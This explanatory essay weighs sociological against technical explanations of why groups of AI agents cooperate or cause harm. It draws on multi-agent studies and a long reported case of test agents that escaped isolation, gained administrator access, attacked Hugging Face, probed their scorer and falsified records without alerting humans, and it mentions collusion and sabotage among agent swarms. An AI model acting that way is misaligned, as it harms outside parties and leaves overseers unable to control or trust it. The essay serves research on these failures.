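# Sociology and computer science as explanations of why groups of AI agents cooperate or cause harm

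## Two ways to explain what a group of AI agents does

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools and a memory, so that it can act towards a goal. The model produces a command or a message, the software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model produces the next step. Several agents that can affect one another make up a multi-agent system. A large group of agents working in parallel, often copies of one model, is called a swarm, a term that implies nothing about minds.

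During 2025 and 2026, companies and researchers put many such groups to work, and some of the groups did things that no one had written into any agent's instructions. Agents divided labour, passed errors to one another, broke rules together and occasionally damaged resources they shared. Computer science explains this behaviour by how the developer trained the model, what its prompt contained and what the software allowed it to do. A sociological explanation starts from the relations among the agents, as it would for a group of people. Researchers disagree about how much the second explanation adds to the first. This matters in practice because the first tends to lead to retraining a model and the second to rearranging a group.

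### How agents affect one another

*What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, in the magazine Asterisk, describes the turn-by-turn loop that runs each agent in the AI Village, a long-running experiment in which several models share a group chat and pursue goals that people set for them. At the start of a session, the agent receives a prompt that covers who it is, what the Village is, its tools, the current goal, recent chat, its own memory file and a limited history of what it did on its computer. It then takes a single action, such as a click or a chat message. After 40 actions it has to consolidate, which means choosing what to add to the memory file. When that file grows too long, the agent summarises it and continues from the shorter version.

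Other agents' messages enter this loop at two points. They go straight into the prompt, and anything from them that reaches the memory file comes back at the start of every later session, even when the chat itself is no longer in the prompt. One agent's mistake can therefore become part of what another agent starts with, and a summary may well leave out who wrote it or how sure they were.

Messages are the most visible way agents affect each other, but not the only one. Agents also affect each other when they edit the same document or code, or draw on the same budget or computing quota. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira and colleagues, studied agents with most of these connections. They had persistent memory, email accounts, the chat service Discord, file systems and a shell, which let them run commands directly on a computer. Twenty AI researchers interacted with them for two weeks, sometimes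 in good faith and sometimes as attackers. The eleven resulting case studies include unsafe practices passing from one agent to another and uncontrolled consumption of resources. The researchers were looking for failures, so the cases show that such failures can happen but are little evidence of how often they do.

### Why tests have mostly taken one model at a time

Most safety testing has examined a single model on its own, partly because the company doing the testing trains one model, releases it and is responsible for it. Until recently there was also little else to test, since AI use mostly meant one person typing to one chatbot. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that even when agents did work together, one could treat another like any other tool, sending a well-defined request and getting back a well-defined result. Anthropic, which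 develops the Claude models, finds that agents stumble when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers with separate goals and no clear hierarchy.

A single model and a fixed list of tasks also make a manageable experiment, whereas nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of the possible groups. Suppose a tester fills ten places in a group by choosing from five models, each of which can be used more than once. There are 1,001 possible model compositions, meaning which models the group contains and in what proportions. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and if each pair either can or cannot exchange messages, there are about 35 trillion ways to connect the agents in any one of those compositions.

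Such an experiment may miss what happens when many agents interact. Anthropic warns that quirks that are benign in one agent might compound into unwanted results across many. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) conclude more generally that building well-behaved AI one model at a time is not enough, and that safety will depend on the world the agents share. When a group has a property that does not show in tests of its members alone, this is usually called emergence. The term is useful for naming the gap between individual and group test results, but it does not explain where the gap comes from, and the two kinds of explanation differ on that question.

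### Kevin Roose and the case for sociology

In February 2026, the technology journalist Kevin Roose talked about a new social network whose members were supposed to be AI agents. He was speaking in *Moltbook Mania Explained*, an episode of Hard Fork, the podcast he then hosted with Casey Newton. Roose said that AI systems had been able to talk for years, but that many people were now seeing for the first time systems that could take actions and coordinate with each other.

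He described the agents' behavior in the terms one would use for people. He said they made fun of one another and called out members who posted constantly and got no response, which he summed up as "typical Internet forum behavior". After reading out a joke that was immediately followed by a promotion for a cryptocurrency scam, he remarked that the agents "have figured out that part of our social patterns very well". But he also reported a more skeptical view, held by several people who know the technology, that the posts are pattern matching on training data that includes Reddit.

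Those remarks describe behaviour but don't explain it. Some academics go further and argue that sociology, as well as computer science, should help explain why groups of agents collaborate or turn destructive. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026), for example, calls for a "sociology of machines". Proponents of this view can accept that training and software shape what agents do, but they claim that you could not predict what a hundred agents will do together even from a complete account of one agent tested alone.

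An explanation can compare machines to people without being sociological. The headline of CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI*, from October 2026, quotes Roose as saying "We are faced with very intelligent, charming sociopaths". This metaphor attributes the problem to the character of each system, and anyone who took it as a diagnosis would look for a technical fix in how developers train individual models.

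Some sceptics object to anthropomorphism, which means describing a machine in terms made for people, such as wanting, believing or belonging. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls talk of "rogue" agents an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and obscures many important issues. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They want to combine social science with computer science, but they think it is a mistake to treat large models primarily as intelligent agents, and would class them as a new kind of cultural and social technology. On that view, the society most worth studying is presumably the human one that produced the text and uses the models, so a sociology of how agents deal with one another starts in the wrong place.

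### One mistake, explained twice

A technical explanation traces a group's behaviour to the agents' training, model, prompts, software or permissions. A sociological explanation traces it to relations among the members: who is connected to whom, how many members there are, which roles they fill, and their norms and institutions. A norm is a shared expectation about what members of a group do or ought to do. A convention is a norm that settles on one of several choices, any of which would work as long as everyone made the same one, such as which side of the road to drive on. An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles with some way of upholding them.

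Both explanations fit a small mishap in the AI Village. The agents were meant to organise an event, and one of them, running OpenAI's model o3, wrote about a contact list of 93 people that did not exist. The claim spread to every agent, and the group lost more than eight hours to it. The Village team, whom the sociologist Mark Carrigan quotes in *Why we need a machine sociology #4*, attributes the spread to "sycophantic agreement".

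In the technical explanation, o3 generated a plausible falsehood, as language models sometimes do. The other models readily affirmed what they found in the chat because developers train models partly on human ratings, and raters tend to like agreeable answers. The software copied the chat into every prompt, and the memory files carried the claim forward. No step in the loop required an agent to open the list before relying on it. To prevent a repeat, a developer could train the models to agree less easily, or an engineer could add an automatic check that a file exists.

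In the sociological explanation, the error spread because of how the chat room was organized. Every agent could read every other agent's messages, so a single message could spread the error to the whole group. No agent was responsible for checking claims, and the group had no norm that whoever mentions a document must link to it. Each new message of agreement also looked like independent evidence, although all of them relied on a single source. Someone could address this without changing the models, by appointing a checker or having the agents look for the list separately before they discuss it.

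Carrigan favours this second account, and writes of "specific relational structures which lead collaborating agents to fail". Yet he also blames excessive credulity, which could just as well be a trait of the models as of their arrangement. The two accounts also overlap more generally, because in a group of agents a role is often just a line in a prompt, and a norm may be a sentence in a memory file. A computer scientist can therefore restate every sociological cause as text that some model received. That restatement is correct but of limited use, because it leaves out which facts about the group are needed to predict what happens next.

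The strongest sign that facts about relations can predict what a group does comes from outside sociology. Zou (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, studied more than 10,000 communities of language-model agents that repeatedly exchanged messages and revised their opinions on mathematics questions and political statements. Zou borrowed a model from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of a whole material from the forces between its particles. Each agent in the model tends to move towards whatever opinion puts it under less social pressure from the agents it is linked to, with some randomness. The amount of randomness is called the "social temperature". Iron becomes magnetic below a critical temperature because neighbouring atoms line up faster than heat can scatter them, and Zou found that the agent communities were below the equivalent critical social temperature.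 This explains why agents that start out indifferent build up conviction as they interact.

From the opening opinions alone, the model predicted how individual agents' opinions would change better than the standard baselines did. It also worked for communities with patterns of connection that were not in the data used to fit it. The model does not refer to wants or beliefs, so the charge of anthropomorphism does not apply. But a technical explanation is still needed, because Zou estimated the temperature and the strength of the ties from the behavior of these particular agents, and differently trained agents might well produce different estimates.

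### Cooperation is one question and harm another

A group of AI agents can cooperate well and still cause harm, because cooperation is about how well the members fit their actions together, not what results or for whom. In the contact-list affair, the agents failed to cooperate, but the damage was only some wasted hours. The swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, cooperated and caused more serious harm. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark on the swarm's "culture of emergent cooperation".

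In Zou's communities, the same process of mutual influence had welcome or unwelcome effects depending on the question. When a question had a correct answer, communication made the groups more accurate, because agents who held that answer influenced the others most. Political statements have no such answer, and exchanging messages about them often moved group opinion to the right.

The distinction also matters for remedies. Anthropic reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage among swarms of Claude agents. Training agents to work together better might well reduce coordination failures, which are a lack of cooperation, but increase collusion, which is cooperation at someone else's expense. Explaining why agents cooperate therefore doesn't by itself explain why they cause harm.

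### Changing one thing at a time

A single incident is rarely enough to decide between the two kinds of explanation, because it shows only one combination of models and setting. "Setting" here means the size of the group, who can message whom, the roles and rules, and the resources the agents share. The problem with the contact list occurred once, with one mix of models in one chat room. To find the cause, researchers could replace o3, or the agents that agreed with it, and keep the setting the same. They could then keep the original agents and change the setting, for example by adding a checker or cutting some of the links between agents.

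Psychologists argued for decades over whether a person's traits or situation better explains what that person does. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* extends this debate to AI agents and proposes studying their individual traits together with how they interact.

A hypothetical example about cheating shows why both comparisons are necessary. Cheating here means getting a task scored as done in a way that the people who set it did not intend or had forbidden. Two models, A and B, each attempt a set of tasks alone and then in a group of copies of themselves.

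| Share of runs with cheating (invented figures) | Alone | In a group |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 40% |
| Model B | 4% | 6% |

How often the agents cheat depends on model and setting jointly, which is called an interaction effect. Moving from alone to a group adds 2 points for model B, and swapping B for A adds nothing when the agents work alone. If these effects simply added up, A in a group would cheat in 4 + 2 + 0 = 6% of runs, but it cheats in 40%. The interaction accounts for the remaining 34 points. Someone who saw only part of the table would miss this and conclude that the two models are equally safe (from the single-agent results), that groups corrupt agents (from model A's results), or that A is simply the worse model (from the group results).

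We cannot divide those 34 points between the model and the group, just as we cannot say how much of a field's area comes from its length. But either using model B or keeping model A out of groups like this one would remove them.

If the figures in the table were real data from 100 independent runs each, 4% and 6% would be statistically indistinguishable, because a count of 4 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 10%. The 40% would still be clearly higher. But agents in the same group influence each other. If ten agents cheat in one chat room, that may be a single event that spread, so a tester would have to count groups as well as agents.

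The table's phrase "keep the setting" is also misleading when every member is a copy of the same model, because replacing A with B changes the agent and all its neighbours at once. Model B may resist bad examples, or it may copy them as readily as A does but never have encountered any, because the agents around it were also B. Putting one B agent among nine A agents would distinguish these explanations. If it still cheats in about 6% of runs, the resistance lies in the model. If its rate rises towards 40%, B's low rate in the original group depended on its neighbours.

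## The proposal for a sociology of machines

The idea that sociologists might study machines is about forty years old. In *Why not a Sociology of Machines?* (1985), the sociologist Steve Woolgar examined how researchers of the time talked about AI. He suggested that his colleagues use AI to reconsider a basic assumption of their discipline, that there is something distinctively social about human behaviour. He was not trying to explain what groups of machines do, a problem that computer scientists had meanwhile encountered on their own.

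### From distributed AI to machine behaviour

Around 1980, some American researchers turned from building one intelligent program to dividing a problem among many cooperating programs, an approach they called distributed AI. One motive was a problem that the computer scientist Carl Hewitt had described: two bodies of knowledge can each be consistent and still lead to opposite conclusions, and logic alone cannot settle which to follow. Hewitt proposed having the programs negotiate. "Negotiation" and "contract" were the first terms the field borrowed from social life.

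The German sociologist Thomas Malsch wanted engineers to borrow sociology's theories as well as its words. In *Naming the Unnamable*, Malsch (2001) argued that everyday experience misleads people about how society works, so anyone who models a society in software should start from sociology. He and his colleagues named this programme socionics, after bionics, which takes designs from living things. The German National Research Foundation funded it for six years and required sociologists and computer scientists to apply in pairs. More than twenty pairs applied, and six received funding.

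Looking back, Malsch and Schulz-Schaeffer (2007), in *Socionics*, identified the central difficulty as sociology's old problem of social order, which is how order can hold among agents that each decide for themselves. They quote two engineers who admit that "we have direct engineering control only on agent's local activities", although the task concerns the whole system. A company that trains one model and sells it to customers who run many copies together is in much the same position.

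Two later proposals widened the subject. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) proposed that researchers observe machines much as biologists observe animals, at three scales: single machines, collectives of machines, and mixed groups of machines and people. It pointed out that even someone who can read a system's source code often cannot predict its output, and that the people who build such systems are rarely trained in experimental method or social theory. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) called for a "new sociology of humans and machines". Its evidence came mostly from simpler software, such as trading algorithms and Wikipedia bots. By 2025 there was also a sizeable literature on language models. Jia and Zhao (2025) reviewed 270 studies in the social science of these models and identified three areas, one of which was groups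 of interacting models.

### Person and situation

*Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, from January 2026, makes the most detailed case for a sociology of agents that run on language models. It begins by contrasting them with agents trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning, the method computer scientists had mostly used to study learning in groups. Those agents start out knowing almost nothing, and interaction changes their weights, the numbers inside a model that determine its output. A language-model agent starts with weights that already reflect an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about how people treat one another. Talking to other agents changes the model's input text but not its weights. The model adjusts its output to that text, which researchers call in-context learning.

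The analogy is therefore with psychology's debate over how much behavior depends on the person and how much on the situation. For an AI agent, training supplies the "person", while the prompt and the messages from other agents supply the "situation".

The paper also draws on classic sociologists, including George Herbert Mead, who distinguished the "me", the community attitudes a person has absorbed, from the "I" that responds spontaneously. The paper matches the "me" to what a model learned from human text and the "I" to its response in a particular context. This pairing gives new names to parts of a language model but leads to no predictions about them.

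Their formal definition of an interacting group is more useful. Each agent *i* has an internal state *h*ᵢ. At every step it receives an observation of its environment, *e*ᵢ, and information from other agents, *d*ᵢ. A function *f*ᵢ turns these into the agent's next state, and a function φ determines what each agent receives, given the states of all of them:

*h*ᵢ(t+1) = *f*ᵢ( *e*ᵢ(t+1), *d*ᵢ(t+1) )

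( *d*₁(t+1), …, *d*ₙ(t+1) ) = φₜ( *h*₁(t), …, *h*ₙ(t) )

Roughly, *f*ᵢ is the person and φ is a large part of the situation. Someone who tests an agent alone learns about *f*ᵢ only on the inputs tested, and learns nothing about φ.

An invented example shows how much φ can matter. Ten identical agents each repeat a claim if at least two of the agents they hear from have made it, and they never withdraw a claim. Two of them start with the same false claim. If everyone hears everyone, all ten hold it one step later. If the agents are instead arranged in a ring, each hears only its two neighbours. When the two mistaken agents sit side by side, each of their other neighbours hears the claim from just one source, so it never spreads beyond the original two. When exactly one agent sits between them, that agent adopts the claim and the spread stops at three. The agents and the initial error are the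 same in all three cases.

The example is also relevant to an objection the ten authors consider, that models with similar training behave alike and so leave little for a social theory to explain. They reply that identical agents can still produce different group outcomes, depending on where they start and how they are connected.

### The other three pillars

Two of the proposal's four "pillars" are interactionist theory and causal inference, the set of methods for working out what caused what. The standard tools of causal inference assume that treating one subject leaves the others unaffected, and agents that exchange messages violate this assumption constantly. However, researchers can do experiments with agents that they could never do with people. They can reload a group of agents, change one prompt and rerun the same situation many times, whereas a sociologist cannot rerun a strike with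 one worker replaced.

The paper looks to information theory for measurements, and suggests mutual information, or how much one agent's output reveals about another's, as a sign of shared norms. Suppose two agents each choose between two file formats, and each picks either format half the time. The mutual information is one bit if their choices always match and zero if they choose independently. But two copies of one model would also match if both read the same changing instructions, even if they had never exchanged a message, so a high score cannot distinguish a norm from a common cause. Transfer entropy comes closer, since it measures how much one agent's past output improves a prediction of another's next output, compared with a prediction from the second agent's past output alone. It could help to identify leaders and followers, though an unseen third party who influences both at different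 times can still make one appear to lead the other.

The remaining pillar, the sociology of machines itself, would study how roles, incentives and patterns of contact among agents lead to coordination, conflict, norms and rule-breaking. The authors think earlier scholars concentrated too much on what machines do to people. They also expect human sociology to be only a starting point, because it is unlikely to fully explain or predict what autonomous agents do together.

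They acknowledge that a behaviour an agent developed in a group may vanish when someone moves the agent elsewhere without its context, because interaction does not change its weights. Any "culture" such a group has must therefore be stored in the prompts, memory files and shared documents, where an engineer can read or delete it.

### Relations, conversation and collective intelligence

Mark Carrigan's posts come from the sociological side and are much more informal. Carrigan (2026) wrote *Why we need a machine sociology #1* in response to a product in which one agent delegates work to subagents. He asked what relations form within such a system and between separate systems, and how both connect to relations among people. Shortly afterwards, in *Why we need a machine sociology #2*, Carrigan (2026) suspected that people were behind much of the supposed agent conversation on the social network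 Moltbook, but still took the site seriously as a preview of agents meeting at scale.

Carrigan's boldest claim, made in the title of his fourth post, is that the "relational configuration" of agents determines their success. Besides the phantom contact list, he quotes the AI Village team on a gaming contest. Agents announced which games they were winning, others switched to those games, and the imitators scored higher than they would have alone. When the team repeated the exercise without the shared chat, agents stayed with whichever game they had tried first. This is better evidence than the contact list because the team changed the arrangement and compared the results. But the two cases together count against the word "determines". An open chat room spread a useful tip in the contest and a falsehood in the case of the contact list, so the arrangement alone did not decide whether the agents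 succeeded.

Lai, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation*, asked researchers to study "free-formed" collectives, whose members have no assigned roles or tasks and choose whom to interact with. They put ten agents, all running Anthropic's Claude 2.1, in a simulated cocktail party. In each of 30 rounds, agents sent invitations, accepted or declined the ones they received, and talked in pairs until one agent left. Over time, agents increasingly chose the same partners, and the conversations of close pairs became less like everyone else's.

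The researchers then had agents play a public goods game in pairs. Each player gets $100 and decides how much to put in a pot, which grows by a factor of 1.3 before the two split it equally. A player who contributes a dollar gets only 65 cents back, so each player always earns more by keeping the money. But if both contribute everything, each ends up with $130.

| Average contribution | No earlier conversation | Pair who had often talked | Pair who had never talked to each other |
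|---|---|---|---|
| Before meeting a player who gives nothing | $72.50 | $87.80 | $97 |

Agents with no earlier conversations cut their next contribution by $38.50 after meeting a player who gave nothing. Two groups of party guests cut theirs by $20.25 and $13.25. Bad behaviour also spread further among the agents with no earlier conversations. Those who met someone who had met the selfish player reduced their contributions from $80 to $27, but this indirect contact had no effect on the party guests.

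Lai and colleagues attribute these results to trust and social norms that grew out of interaction. That is doubtful, because the last column of the table shows that two agents who had never spoken to each other gave more than two who had spoken often, so acquaintance cannot explain the results. Perhaps any long, friendly transcript in a model's prompt makes its next move more generous. The researchers found the party talk relentlessly positive, even sycophantic. Giving a solitary agent an equally friendly transcript from strangers would help test this. All the guests came from one party, so the experiment is closer to a single case than the number of repeated games suggests. The models are also now several generations old.

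The best-known version of the argument is *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in the journal *Science* by Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026). They reject the idea of a single machine mind that improves itself without limit. They argue that past leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, and that the next will come from large mixed societies of people and agents. They also cite evidence from single models. When working on a hard problem, some reasoning models write out something like a debate among several viewpoints, and this conversational structure accounts for part of their advantage in accuracy. However, one set of weights produces all the viewpoints, so computer science can explain this result just as easily.

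They want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves, and their case for this does not depend on the prediction. Social scientists have spent a century studying how team size, hierarchy, division of labour and conflict affect what groups achieve, but almost nobody has applied this work to AI reasoning.

The network scientist Petter Holme replied in a friendly blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, objecting that groups have mechanisms of collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence. Human knowledge may have reached a point where the two cancel out, in which case a society of agents that learned from us would get stuck where we are. Holme complains that nobody knows whether this is so, yet people with vested interests are promising a breakthrough. All three essayists belong to a Google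 research team. He would like everyone to stop arguing from analogies with human society, though he admits that he has just done so himself. Developers optimise agents for their own purposes, and those agents may soon stop resembling people in the ways the analogy requires.

Holme's objection weakens the forecast more than the research programme, because a finding about human committees can still suggest an experiment on agents, provided that someone runs it. The proposal also has fewer independent sources than its number of titles suggests. James Evans co-wrote the cocktail-party study, the interactionist paper and the Science essay. He even co-wrote, with Farrell and Gopnik, the article that warns against treating large models primarily as intelligent agents.

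### The weak claim: engineers overlook social variables

These writers move between two claims that need separate tests. The weaker claim is that social science adds variables that engineers overlook, such as who is connected to whom or what role each agent has. It would be false if knowing how the group is arranged could not improve a forecast based on how every agent behaves alone.

On that test the evidence is fairly good, though much of it comes from groups that include people. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers hid cooperative bots among human players. A few bots could raise cooperation, especially when they were spread through the network instead of sharing the same partners. The bots ran the same program wherever they were placed, so the difference came from their position. But another experiment with well-dispersed bots found no improvement, so spreading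 bots out does not reliably raise cooperation. Zou's forecasts of opinion change among language-model agents pass a version of the test, since they use the pattern of connections and beat the standard baselines.

People's beliefs about an agent can also affect whether they cooperate with it. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment in which people repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a partner. The partner was either a person or a bot, and the researchers sometimes lied to participants about which it was. Bots were better than people at getting cooperation, but they lost this advantage when participants learned they were bots, an effect the researchers would have missed if they had tested only the bots' strategy.

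It is less clear whether engineers overlook such things. In 1993, the computer scientist Nicholas Jennings was already writing about agents that spread misleading information, compete for resources and undo one another's work. La Malfa and colleagues, whose criticism the interactionist paper tries to answer, complain that today's builders of language-model groups neglect principles that computer scientists established long ago in multi-agent research.

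Some useful variables also come from outside sociology. In simulations, pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices high without exchanging messages, and economists have a well-developed theory of collusion to explain this. The weak claim is right that the arrangement of a group matters, but that does not mean sociologists are always the best people to explain its effects.

### The strong claim: the agents and their software are not enough

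Tsvetkova and colleagues write that collective outcomes "cannot be deduced from either human or machine behavior alone", and the interactionist paper similarly says that one cannot explain them by analysing agents or environments in isolation. The qualifiers "alone" and "in isolation" make both claims much weaker than the claim that nobody can explain the group's behaviour from the agents and their software at all.

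Whether the strong claim is true depends on what "software" includes. If it means only the program that runs each agent, the claim is true but rather trivial. In the ring of ten, for example, the rule inside each agent is not enough to work out how many will end up wrong. But the software also includes φ, which routes the messages, so the strong claim is false for a closed group of agents. The agents' rules, φ, the starting states and whatever the agents observe are together enough to explain the outcome, and in the ring anyone could calculate it with a pencil. Real agents involve some randomness, but an experimenter who restored the same models, prompts, random draws and message routing should in principle get the same behaviour again.

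A more modest version of the proposal is still defensible, because a complete record of what the agents did would not show which parts of it mattered. The sociological account of the contact-list incident identifies a few parts as important, and it predicts that the same thing should happen if a different model invents the list. If the error still spreads after researchers replace the models, the account explains something that a description of o3's training would miss. If the error spreads only among models that agree too readily, the account has attributed to the group an effect that comes from a trait of the models.

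The strong claim is more plausible when people take part. In one cryptocurrency market, human traders rushed to buy after a bot had bought. The bot's code alone could not explain the rush, because the traders were part of the cause. This is a good reason to study the people around AI agents, but sociologists hardly need a new discipline to do that.

### Agents without lasting identities

Language models now routinely act on vague instructions, whether or not they understand them. This weakens an objection that the sociologist Alan Wolfe raised to any sociology of machines in 1991. According to The Washington Spectator, he argued that machines lack the human ability to act in ambiguous contexts.

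A harder objection is that sociological concepts depend on facts about people that may not hold for AI agents. A reputation belongs to someone who persists over time, an interest is something a person stands to gain or lose, and a sanction works because its target wants to avoid it. An AI agent may start each session with only the notes someone chose to keep, so deleting a line from its memory file can completely undo a punishment. It can also split into several copies, and then it is unclear which copy owes the debt or deserves the blame.

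One reply is that institutions depend more on roles than on the individuals who fill them. Evans and colleagues argue that a court works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined positions, whoever occupies them. This reply addresses the problem of identity better than the problem of sanctions. Judges keep to their role partly because a higher court can overturn their rulings and a scandal can end their careers. An AI agent in that position has no career to lose, so something else has to keep it to the rules.

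Socionics gave a more radical answer by looking for social structure in messages instead of in individuals. One project, following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, defined reputation as the visibility of a message, which rises when other messages refer to it and fades with age. This definition does not require the message's author to persist. It fits the contact-list affair quite well, because a claim gained standing there through repetition. The drawback of attaching reputation to messages is that a message cannot be punished.

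Researchers can also study interests and sanctions as observable behavior, without assuming that the agents have an inner life. Yasseri and colleagues recommend separating what a machine does from the intentions people read into it, because a familiar social pattern may come from an unfamiliar process. When the agents in the public goods game gave less after meeting a selfish player, they behaved as if they were protecting an interest. An experimenter can measure how large that reaction is, how long it lasts and whether it continues after the transcript is deleted. If it disappears with the transcript, it can still be called a sanction, but it is much more fragile than a sanction among people.

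Engineers could instead give agents the missing properties. Antikythera's *The Silicon Interior*, by the same three writers as the *Science* essay, proposes persistent identities, with cryptographic marks that show when one session continues another, and perhaps legal personhood through companies. It concedes that many agents lack a stable identity now. Researchers could test the objection by running the same agents with and without lasting names and seeing whether reputation begins to affect what they do.

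Before language models existed, some engineers of electronic marketplaces proposed a simpler way to make sanctions work. Malsch and Schulz-Schaeffer report that these engineers wanted to do without both behavioural rules and entry checks, and to require only that every agent be traceable to a person or company responsible for its actions. A fine would then affect that person or company, even if the agent had no interests of its own. An explanation of the agent's behaviour in such a market would have to include its owner's interests.

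## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI describes this as the first known case of a collective of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

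The ExploitGym agents are a useful test case because nobody designed their group. Unlike the agents in the AI Village, they made their own meeting place, so any roles or norms they had must have come from their training, their tasks or one another.

### Three groups in three months

In *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, Patel (2026) divides the events among three successive groups of agents. The first formed while OpenAI was still training the models. On 12 May, an agent could not reach a file it needed for its task, so it left a note asking for the file on an internal service that agents used to install software. All the agents used the same login for this service, and the next day others began to find such notes and write their own. By late May some agents had reached the internet, and by the end of June some had administrator access to the service. Their traffic crashed the service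 on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, and rebuilding it erased the notes.

An internal team at OpenAI had already noticed the messages in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and less than a day later agents were leaving each other messages again. The main message board began late on 8 July, when an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 asked for ideas about a task it had concluded was impossible. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. On 11 July, hundreds of agents turned to breaking into Hugging Face. Most of these agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside the group shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the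 rest on 13 July.

On 19 July, agents in the third group gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Some of them ran a different internal model and used material that earlier agents had left on the shared service. A security alert that day started an investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI connected its agents to the attack that Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier.

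### What the investigators could see

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, covers all three groups and the training that preceded them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out the same day. It is by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked for the investigation and limited it to the period around the attack.

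The three visited OpenAI's offices three times, for two days each. They had a copy of the board with about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, and eventually about 1,300 transcripts. A transcript records an agent's actions and its "chain of thought", the text a model generates as it works out what to do next.

Their most important check was to draw 100 messages at random from the board and try to find who had written each. On the second visit, this showed that the roughly 285 transcripts they had contained only a minority of the activity. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, and when they repeated the check, they identified who had written 99 out of 100 messages. Almost everything they report about large joint projects comes from the third visit. Until then, as Cotra explained in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, they did not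 know how much of the agents' talk of holds and vetoes was functional and how much was play-acting.

The investigators' evidence had many gaps. They had one transcript from before the rebuild and none from the third group. Their remit did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, so OpenAI's account is the only one available on that question. They could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI could also redact their report, and it withheld the exact number of agents it had launched. At least 96 transcripts contain entries that the agents had falsified, though all the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

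Three people could not read all 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (the short chunks of text that models process), so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They warn that its summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. Such exaggeration would favour the sociological explanation, so the counts from plain text searches deserve more trust than the anecdotes.

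### Who did what on the board

Wijk and colleagues sorted the messages automatically, mainly by the labels that agents put at the start of them.

| Type of message, 7–13 July | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 | 53% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 27% |
| Results | 6,716 | 10% |
| Coordination, such as assignments and vetoes | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automated logs | 3,115 | 4% |

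These add up to 70,288 messages, and the agents also exchanged at least 5,161 files. The totals are approximate, because the investigators elsewhere count closer to 63,000 messages. On either count, the agents used the board mostly to swap information, and they tried to organise others in only about one message in twenty.

Because OpenAI ran many copies of each task, agents often met others with the same task, and some of these formed teams. PHASEONE10841 gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget, so it could run longer. The newcomer became the board's main coordinator. It sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of the total while it was active, and agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Because the sample was so small, the true share could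 be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

The roles of planner and executor overlapped. The coordinator did technical work itself, and other agents took charge of a single project or a shared resource. Some sought volunteers for experiments that could ruin the volunteer's own task.

Many of those experiments were attempts to learn how the scorer worked. Some could return a result only after the agent running them had submitted its answer and stopped, so that agent could not use the result. Recruiters preferred agents that had little budget left. One agent promised to take part in a risky experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another pressed it to "please honor commit", and the first agent seems to have given in. A different agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget, but finally reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that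 had first proposed these experiments withdrew from its own because it estimated that the risk to its task was too high for what the others would learn.

Agents also argued with each other. They announced plans, invited vetoes and usually obeyed them. When one agent suggested emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. But one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, and other agents ignored requests to pause.

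Open refusal was rare. The investigators describe one agent that called the Hugging Face activity malicious and stayed out of it, and another that took part but refused to delete or restart the company's machines. There may have been more refusals, because the investigators searched less systematically for ethical objections than for attempts to alert people. Across all the transcripts, three to six agents considered telling a human what was happening, but none did.

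### The technical causes

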